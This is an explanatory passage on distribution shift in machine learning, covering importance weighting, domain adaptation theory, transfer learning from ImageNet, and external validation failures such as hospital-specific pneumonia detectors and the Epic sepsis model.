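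Researchers can also use the procedure to choose how strongly to weight the training data. Sugiyama and colleagues raise each training weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the day-and-night example, lowering the power from 1 to 0.5 increases the effective sample size from 360 to 800 but reduces the night images' share of the total weight from half to a quarter.

In one simulation they fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve, with most of the target inputs in a region where training points were sparse. They tried eleven powers on each of 1,000 datasets. The average test error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose the power and 0.077 when the weighted version did, close to the 0.069 achieved by the best power in hindsight. The gain was smaller in a simulated classification task, where the weighted version reduced the error rate from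 13.2% to 10.8%.

Results on real data were modest. Sugiyama and colleagues tried to tell apart two kinds of signal in 14 datasets of brain activity recorded from five people. The training and test recordings came from different sessions, and they estimated the weights from unlabelled signals in the test session. Weighted cross-validation led to fewer errors than ordinary cross-validation in three datasets and the same number in the other eleven. It did better than a classifier trained without weights in five datasets and worse in one. The largest drop in error rate, from 22.5% to 17.5%, came from a test set of only 30 signals, a difference of one or two signals.

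The same idea works for label shift if the developer replaces the weights with P_target(y) / P_source(y). For the diagnostic model that moved from a clinic with 20% prevalence to a screening programme with 2%, the weight is 0.1 for an ill patient and 1.225 for a healthy one. To calculate these weights, the developer has to know the prevalence in the programme.

### A bound on the target error

Importance weighting relies on covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took a different approach, which allows the relation between input and label to change as well. Let H be the set of models that a developer might choose from, such as all linear classifiers. For every model h in H,

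target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that h labels wrongly. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on how often models in H disagree on them. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the model in H for which that sum is lowest.

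The proof has three steps:

1. On the target, h makes mistakes at most as often as h* does, plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree on the target at most ½ d_HΔH more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their source errors added together.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and both errors of h*, which sum to λ.

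In the day-and-night example, two models might agree on every day image and disagree on every night image. They would disagree on 10% of source images and 50% of target images, so half the divergence is 40 percentage points. Even with λ at zero, the bound is 43.8%, whereas the true target error is 11%. The bound is loose here because it allows for the worst pair of models in H.

A developer can estimate the divergence without task labels by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. The developer takes equal numbers of source and target inputs, marks the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, and trains a model from H to separate them. If its error rate is e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e). An error rate of 50%, the same as guessing, gives 0, and perfect separation gives the maximum of 2. In the example, the best rule is to call every night image "target" and every day image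 "source". This rule misclassifies 10% of source images and 50% of target images, so e is 30% and half the divergence is again 0.4.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can be too low. Finding the best separating classifier is computationally hard, and even the best one in H gives only a lower limit on the HΔH-divergence, which compares pairs of models. A classifier's failure to separate data from two hospitals therefore does not prove that the hospitals are close in the sense the bound requires.

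When the divergence is estimated from samples, the bound includes an extra term for sampling error, 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m). Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models in H are. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers of VC dimension 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews from each domain, the term is about 9.7, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each domain.

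The theory's numbers were too large to be useful, so the experiments tested whether it ranked sources correctly. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews of clothing, using classifiers trained partly on reviews of other products. Sources that a classifier could more easily separate from clothing reviews led to more errors, as the theory predicted.

The developer cannot check λ in this way, because λ includes the target error of h*, and measuring that requires target labels. With enough labels to measure it accurately, the developer could train on the target directly. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was small for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a frying pan. But λ can be as large as 1, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs with swapped labels, where the divergence is zero but every model's source and target errors add up to 100%.

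### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift cannot substitute for either a small divergence or a small λ. Their result applies to any method that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the divergence and λ are both small, ordinary training on the source is enough. If covariate shift holds but only one of the two is small, every method has a case where its target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. More data of the same kind does not help.

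A simplified version of one of their constructions uses the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000 as inputs. The source contains only odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even numbers. Models in H predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Any range contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no number occurs in both domains and so none changes its label. But the even numbers could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the developer would see the same data in both cases. A model's error rates on the target in these two cases always add up to 100%.

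Giving the even numbers a tiny probability in the source would meet the formal condition for importance weighting, but a sample of realistic size would still contain none of them. Real data can present the same problem, since an X-ray from a second hospital is never identical to one from the first. Covariate shift guarantees matching labels only for inputs that appear in both places, so a method must also assume that similar images have similar labels to apply what it has learned to a new image.

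Ben-David and colleagues also showed that weighting can do harm. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source, because a threshold at 1 would misclassify 20%. If all target inputs lie above 0.9, weighting gives the other training inputs no weight and moves the threshold to 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The developer sees the same data in both cases. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but adding the odd-and-even trick above 0.9 makes the assumption hold in both.

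### Later theory

Ben-David and Urner (2012) later showed, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the number of examples domain adaptation requires grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under covariate shift, with strong further assumptions and a small set of models that includes a perfect one. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target distribution, and no more labelled examples are needed than in ordinary learning.

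Under importance weighting, the effective sample size is the number of records divided by the average squared weight on the source. In the day-and-night example, that average is 2.78, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 360. The average squared weight can be infinite for continuous inputs. If source and target are bell curves with the same centre, it is infinite once the target's variance reaches twice the source's. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (2022) reports that Ma and colleagues proved that a common regression method learns at nearly the best possible rate if the average squared weight is finite and the developer truncates the weights by capping them. Truncation steadies the estimate but biases it. In the day-and-night example, a cap of 3 would lower the estimated risk from 11% to 7%.

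Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) point out that extreme weights also rule out margins of error like Hoeffding's and leave only weaker ones, such as Chebyshev's. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens Hoeffding's margin by a factor of 1.4 and Chebyshev's by a factor of 7. Several proposed corrections to the weights make weighting more stable where its assumptions hold, but they cannot supply inputs missing from the source or make it possible to measure λ without target labels.

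### What later techniques assume instead

Every later technique therefore needs its own assumption about how the domains are related. Tamang and colleagues group techniques by the target data they require: transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces domain generalisation to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples, where collecting data from each new patient in advance was impractical. Without target data, developers usually rely on several related source domains, hoping that patterns common to all of them will also hold in a new one.

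| Technique | Target data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled | The relation between input and label is unchanged, and the source covers every target input |
| Domain adaptation with learned features | Unlabelled | In some set of features the domains look alike and one classifier works for both |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model | Labelled | Features from the earlier task are useful for the new one |
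| Invariant risk minimisation | None | Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain |
| Training on diverse data | None | The target resembles a mixture of the sources |

Domain adaptation with learned features can reduce the divergence between two domains while increasing λ, the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve across both. Suppose 20% of patients are ill at one hospital and 2% at another, and a network learns features with the same distribution at both. Any classifier using those features then flags the same proportion of patients as ill at each hospital. Its error at each is at least the difference between the proportion it flags and the proportion who are ill, so its two errors add up to at least 18%.

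Ben-David and colleagues extended their bound to several sources, which gives some theoretical support for training on diverse data. One version uses the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources, which can be much smaller than the divergence between the target and any single source. If one set of images is 90% day, another is 90% night, and the target is split evenly, half the divergence from the target is 0.4 for each set alone and zero for an equal mixture of the two.

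Labelled target examples help most directly. Ben-David and colleagues also derived a bound for training on a mixture of source and target labels, in which the best share to give the source data shrinks as target labels accumulate. With values similar to those in their review experiments, and ignoring constants, the bound is lowest without any source data once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, however many source examples are available. This is because the target sample alone then gives a lower error than the mismatch between the domains would allow. With fewer target labels, source data can still reduce the error if they are plentiful and close enough to the target.

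## Transfer learning from large datasets, 2010–2019

By the early 2010s, image researchers had one very large source of labels in ImageNet, whose standard training set contains about 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "tabby cat" or "volcano". A hospital with 5,000 labelled eye scans can start from a neural network that has already learned to classify these photographs. It would gain nothing by adding the photographs to its own training data, however they were weighted, because none of the classes is an eye disease.

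### Source and target tasks

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) gave widely used definitions of a domain, a task and transfer learning. A domain is a set of possible inputs with a distribution over them, P(X). A task is a set of possible labels with a relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). Transfer learning uses what a model learned from a source domain and task to improve its predictions for a target domain and task, when the domains, the tasks or both differ. Many later authors also include the labels in the domain.

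One of their examples is a model that works out a phone's position from the strength of nearby WiFi signals. Signal strengths vary between devices, so a model trained on one device may do badly on another, even though the task is the same. The methods of the previous section mostly address cases like this, where the target has no labels. Moving from ImageNet to eye scans also changes the task, so the developer needs at least some labelled target examples.

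### Feature extraction and fine-tuning

An image network works in layers. Each layer turns the output of the one before it into new features, and the last layer turns the final features into a score for every class. Developers have two standard ways to reuse such a network. Feature extraction keeps its weights fixed:

1. Remove the last layer, which produces the 1,000 ImageNet scores.
2. Run every target image through the remaining layers and record the features that come out.
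3. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on these features and the target labels.

Fine-tuning changes the weights:

1. Replace the last layer with a new one that has random weights and one output per target class.
2. Continue training the whole network on the target data at a low learning rate, so that each step changes the pretrained weights only slightly.
3. Use a validation set to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop.

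ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 23.6 million weights and passes 2,048 features to its last layer. To classify five grades of eye disease, feature extraction trains only a new last layer, which has 5 × 2,048 weights and 5 constants, or 10,245 numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts all 23.6 million weights, so it can fit the target data more closely but also overfit more easily. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) therefore advised freezing the copied layers when the target dataset is small and the network is large.

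Later results favoured fine-tuning more often than this advice suggests. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared fine-tuning with feature extraction on 192 combinations of network and dataset, and fine-tuning was more accurate in 179. With only 47 to 800 training images, feature extraction did about as well or better.

### Which layers transfer

Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn similar features in their first layer, which respond to edges at particular angles or to patches of colour. Edges and colours matter in almost any image, but the last layer is specific to the classes the network was trained on. Yosinski and colleagues measured where between these layers the features stop being general.

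Yosinski et al. (2014) split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from the B network.

A network trained on B in the ordinary way classified 62.5% of images correctly. Copying one or two layers from A barely changed accuracy, but copying four or more lowered it noticeably, by 8 percentage points with seven layers. The control also lost accuracy in the middle layers, even though its features had been learned on B. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and that new upper layers could not restore this fit while the lower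 ones stayed frozen. This accounts for most of the loss at layers three to five, while the loss at layers six and seven is mainly due to features specific to A.

The loss in accuracy grew when the tasks were less alike. It reached 25 points at the seventh layer when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. Even these features were better than random ones, since networks with three or more frozen random layers did little better than guessing.

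Fine-tuning the copied layers eliminated the losses. The fine-tuned networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on B, even though B contained many images. They were also 1.4 points more accurate than controls trained for just as long, so longer training does not explain the gain.

### Whether better ImageNet models transfer better

Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets. These had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and covered subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.99 with feature extraction and 0.96 with fine-tuning. (They converted accuracies to log-odds first, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.)

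The correlation of 0.99 depends on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues obtained it by retraining all 16 with the same settings. When they used publicly available versions instead, the correlation for feature extraction was low and not statistically significant. Some common training techniques changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. A developer who plans to freeze a network therefore can't rely on its ImageNet score alone. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to these training settings.

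Part of a better network's advantage comes from its design rather than its ImageNet weights. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same networks from random weights, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the target dataset was still 0.86 for the larger datasets, though it was weak for those with fewer than 10,000 images.

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations, but the gain was very small on two datasets. The best network identified 93.3% of car models with pretraining and 92.7% without, and for aircraft the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has 12,455 car photographs to the car dataset's 8,144, but it sorts them into only 10 broad classes, while the car dataset distinguishes 196 models. A network can tell a sports car from other kinds of car without learning many of the details that separate one model year from the next.

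Pretraining also saved time. On average across the datasets, a fine-tuned network came close to its best accuracy after about 1,150 training steps, while one trained from scratch needed about 19,500.

### When training from scratch catches up

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) asked whether pretraining still helps when the target dataset is large. Their main task was to find and outline every object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained the same detector with and without ImageNet pretraining, on the full COCO training set and on parts of it. The usual score for this task is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

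| COCO training images | AP with pretraining | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pretraining made no difference to the final score with 10,000 images or more, but a large difference with 3,500 or fewer. The comparison on the smaller sets slightly favours pretraining, because the three researchers tuned the training settings for the pretrained detector and reused them for the one trained from scratch. Tuning the settings for the detector trained from scratch on 1,000 images raised its score to 5.4, still far below the pretrained detector's 9.9.

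On COCO, training from scratch caught up with pretraining only after a much longer schedule. On the full dataset, a common schedule of 180,000 steps gave a score of 40.3 with pretraining and 36.8 without, and the difference disappeared at around 500,000 steps. Even the long schedule processes far fewer images than ImageNet pretraining, about 8.5 million compared with 128 million (1.28 million images, each used about 100 times), though the COCO images are larger. But developers can usually download a pretrained network, so they don't have to run the pretraining themselves.

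The number of images needed also depends on how many labelled objects each image contains. PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, has about 15,000 training images, yet training from scratch scored only 77.6 on its accuracy measure, against 82.7 with pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect this is because a VOC image contains 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO.

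### Medical images

By 2019, ImageNet pretraining had become standard in medical imaging, where labels are expensive. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested its value on about 250,000 retinal photographs, used to detect diabetic eye disease, and 223,000 chest X-rays. They trained two standard ImageNet networks and four smaller ones, with and without pretraining, and repeated each run three times.

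On the retina images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 96.4% to 96.7% and barely improved the smaller networks. The smallest, with about a twentieth of ResNet-50's weights, scored 95.8% with or without pretraining. It had done far worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the close link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy that Kornblith and colleagues found in ordinary photographs did not hold for the retina images.

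According to *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), these experiments suggest that the mismatch between natural and medical images inhibits transfer. The size of the target dataset is at least as important, because He and colleagues also found no gain from pretraining when the target task had a large dataset of everyday photographs. Raghu and colleagues' results with fewer retina images support this. With 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%. Training from scratch on 10,000 images reached only 93.3%, so pretraining more than halved the number of labels needed to match it. With 50,000 images, the gain from pretraining was only 0.4 points.

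Even in the small-data case, much of the benefit of pretraining did not come from learned image features. A smaller network trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images reached 93.6%, so pretraining partly made up for ResNet-50 being too large for the dataset. Raghu and colleagues also gave ResNet-50 random starting weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the pretrained ones, which kept the scale of the weights but destroyed the features. With 10,000 images, this raised the AUROC from 93.3% to 94.4%, while full pretraining reached 94.8%. Scale alone therefore provided 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. The researchers also compared the features before and after training and found meaningful reuse only in about the lowest two layers, in line with what Yosinski and colleagues had found.

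### Negative transfer

Transfer can also make a model worse. Pan and Yang described this as negative transfer, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formal definition. Let A(S, T) be the model that a training method A produces from source data S and target data T, and let A(∅, T) be the model that the same method produces from the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

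R_target(A(S, T)) > R_target(A(∅, T)).

Both sides of the comparison have to use the same method. Otherwise a poor result might be due to a worse method rather than to the source data.

On the chest X-rays, one of the smaller networks detected consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, with an AUROC of 88.1% when trained from scratch and 86.2% after ImageNet pretraining. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference is larger than the spread between runs. However, this was the largest drop among 25 combinations of network and condition, and some would fall by chance alone. Pretraining lowered the score in nine combinations and raised it in sixteen, by as much as 4.9 points. The score for consolidation fell in four of the five networks, which makes a real effect more likely.

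Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to differences between the source and target distributions, but point out that it also depends on the number of target labels. Without any, a model trained on the target alone can do no better than chance, so almost any source helps. When target labels are plentiful, even a slightly different source can do harm, but the labels also help a developer identify misleading source examples. Wang and colleagues propose a form of importance weighting in which the weights depend on the labels as well as the inputs. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about fifty approaches to the problem. The simplest check for negative transfer is to train a second model without the source data and compare it with the first on a validation set.

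### From images to text

Transfer learning spread through language processing in 2018 with two methods that needed no labelled source dataset. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, starts with a network trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. The developer continues this training on texts from the target domain, such as film reviews, and then trains a classifier on the labelled examples, gradually unfreezing the layers from last to first. Google's BERT learns to predict hidden words in a passage from the text on both sides. The developer then adds an output layer for the new task and fine-tunes the whole network.

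In both cases the correct answers for pretraining come from the text itself. This removes the need for manual labelling, so the source dataset can be far larger and more varied than ImageNet.

### Lower error and robustness

Researchers often confuse two claims about pretraining. The first is that it lowers error on the target distribution when labelled target data are few. The second is that it helps a model stay accurate on domains absent from the target data, such as a second hospital that supplied no images for fine-tuning. The experiments of Yosinski, Kornblith, He and Raghu all tested the first claim, because their test images came from the same datasets as their fine-tuning images.

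Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, provided early evidence related to the second. They accepted the finding of He and colleagues that pretraining may not improve ordinary accuracy, and looked for other benefits. They pretrained networks on a shrunken version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

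- When they replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, pretraining reduced the error, averaged over all levels of corruption, from 28.7% to 15.9%.
- The typical gap between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 13.3 to 3.6 points.
- Networks trained on CIFAR-100 became better at giving unfamiliar images lower confidence than familiar ones, with the AUROC rising from 69.4% to 83.1%.
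- Accuracy on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 87%. This required pretraining on altered images too.

These properties are useful when a model receives unexpected data. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how accurately the networks classified familiar objects in a new domain, so their results support the second claim only indirectly.

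*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly for text, using seven language datasets with realistic distribution shifts. Pretrained models such as BERT lost substantially less accuracy under these shifts than older kinds of model. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, but more diverse pretraining data could help. However, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on partly noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the traditional ones.

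### What larger pretrained models changed

The figures from the 2010s are for networks pretrained on about a million labelled photographs. Some later image models were trained on billions of captioned pictures. Models of this kind, such as CLIP, can perform a new task from a written description, without any labelled examples from that task, and current language models can do the same from written instructions. In the COCO experiments, training from scratch caught up with pretraining at around 10,000 images, but that threshold may not hold for these newer models. Fine-tuning them can also destroy some of the robustness they gained in pretraining, which was less of a concern with earlier networks.

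Pretraining on more data has not made models robust to every shift. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. They measured effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on a shifted dataset than a model trained from scratch with the same ImageNet accuracy would be. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, some pretrained models had a substantial advantage. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs very similar to the original, none gained more than 1.8 points, although the largest was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

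Their explanation is that pretraining helps with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data but does not correct biases within those data. A logistic regression with two features shows why. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes the animal's shape and x₂ measures the image's darkness. If all the fine-tuning images were taken in daylight, x₂ is always 0. Each training step changes w₂ in proportion to x₂, so w₂ keeps its starting value. A random starting value will distort the scores of night images, whereas pretraining on varied photographs can supply a sensible one.

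Now let x₂ indicate whether the photograph was taken indoors, and suppose that 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. Both features vary in the fine-tuning data, so these data alone determine the best values of w₁ and w₂, and training reaches them from any initial weights. The classifier will therefore rely on the setting whether or not it was pretrained, and will make more mistakes where cats are mostly outdoors.

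The proof covers only logistic regression trained until its loss is as low as possible. The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet pictures so that the colour predicted the label during fine-tuning but not during testing. Pretraining gave almost no protection in this case, but it helped considerably when the test pictures were upside down or had tints absent from the fine-tuning data.

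The choice of fine-tuning data is therefore more important than the amount. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 examples chosen to remove a bias was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire dataset.

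## Failures that ordinary test sets missed, 2017–2021

A random split cannot reveal a bias like the one in the indoor cat images, because the test images share it with the training images. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers increasingly tested models on data collected elsewhere, and found several that had passed the usual tests by relying on such biases.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

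Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University's patient network. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images, and both together. For pneumonia, they used the Indiana images only for testing. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the AUROC of each network.

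| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital networks did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.08, and a moderate drop in performance could have gone undetected. The AUROC of the network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana. With its threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, this network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled set and 77% of those in Indiana.

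The score of 0.931 is odd because the same network reached only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. As a result, about 92% of the positive X-rays in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH. In about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the positive X-ray comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, so a program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets them right without using any information about the lungs. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the program gets half of them right by chance. Its AUROC is then about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues computed 0.861 for such a program on the actual test set.

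The same arithmetic accounts for the network's own score. If the network ranked by hospital first, and did as well within each hospital as on the separate test sets, its pooled AUROC would be 0.731 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733, or about 0.93. The high pooled score is therefore not evidence that the network detected pneumonia better than the single-hospital networks did.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the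 network also detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Training and testing within one hospital does not avoid the problem either. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

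A controlled experiment tested whether networks exploit such differences. The researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on pooled test set | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
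| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better on their own test sets did worse in Indiana. The margins of error for Indiana are again wide, at about 0.09, so the exact order in the last column could be partly due to chance. The improvement in the middle column is much too large to be due to chance, and none of it carried over to Indiana.

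In the original comparison, part of the difference in prevalence reflects labelling rather than illness, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Of the three networks, the one trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. Pooling the data may have helped the network slightly while making its internal test score far too high.

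### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike those research networks, the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model reads patient records and warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the patient-record software that more than half of American hospitals use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

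Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis, the AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

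The drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 combines the effects of a new population, a new label and a stricter rule on timing, and the Michigan study does not separate them. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a doctor had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had answered a different question. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported Epic's objection at the time that the Michigan analysis had ignored the tuning hospitals must do before using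 the model.

Later tests at other hospitals gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three of these studies tested the sepsis model, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 11 sites. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the pooled figure would be a poor guide to performance at another hospital. The shortfall from Epic's own results differed between tools. The index of general deterioration scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, whereas the end-of-life index scored 0.76 against 0.89.

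Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported that validation in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital encounters. The new model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

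The new model is clearly better than the old one, but it was not tested at unseen hospitals. All four health systems had first fine-tuned it on their own past patients, and the researchers say they cannot comment on how it performs without that step. Its scores are also not comparable between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. At these thresholds, still only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

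How cases are counted affects the AUROC almost as much as the model does. At Michigan, the AUROC is 0.82 when each hospital stay counts as one case, but 0.72 when each prediction during the stay counts separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published external AUROCs for the first model range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Comparisons between the two versions are therefore safest within a single study.

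### Shortcuts

A network that uses the metal token to predict pneumonia has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other domains. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the term widely known. In its simplest example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star is in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon is in one of the other two. The network does well on new pictures that follow this pattern but fails when the stars and moons change places, because it has learned position instead of shape.

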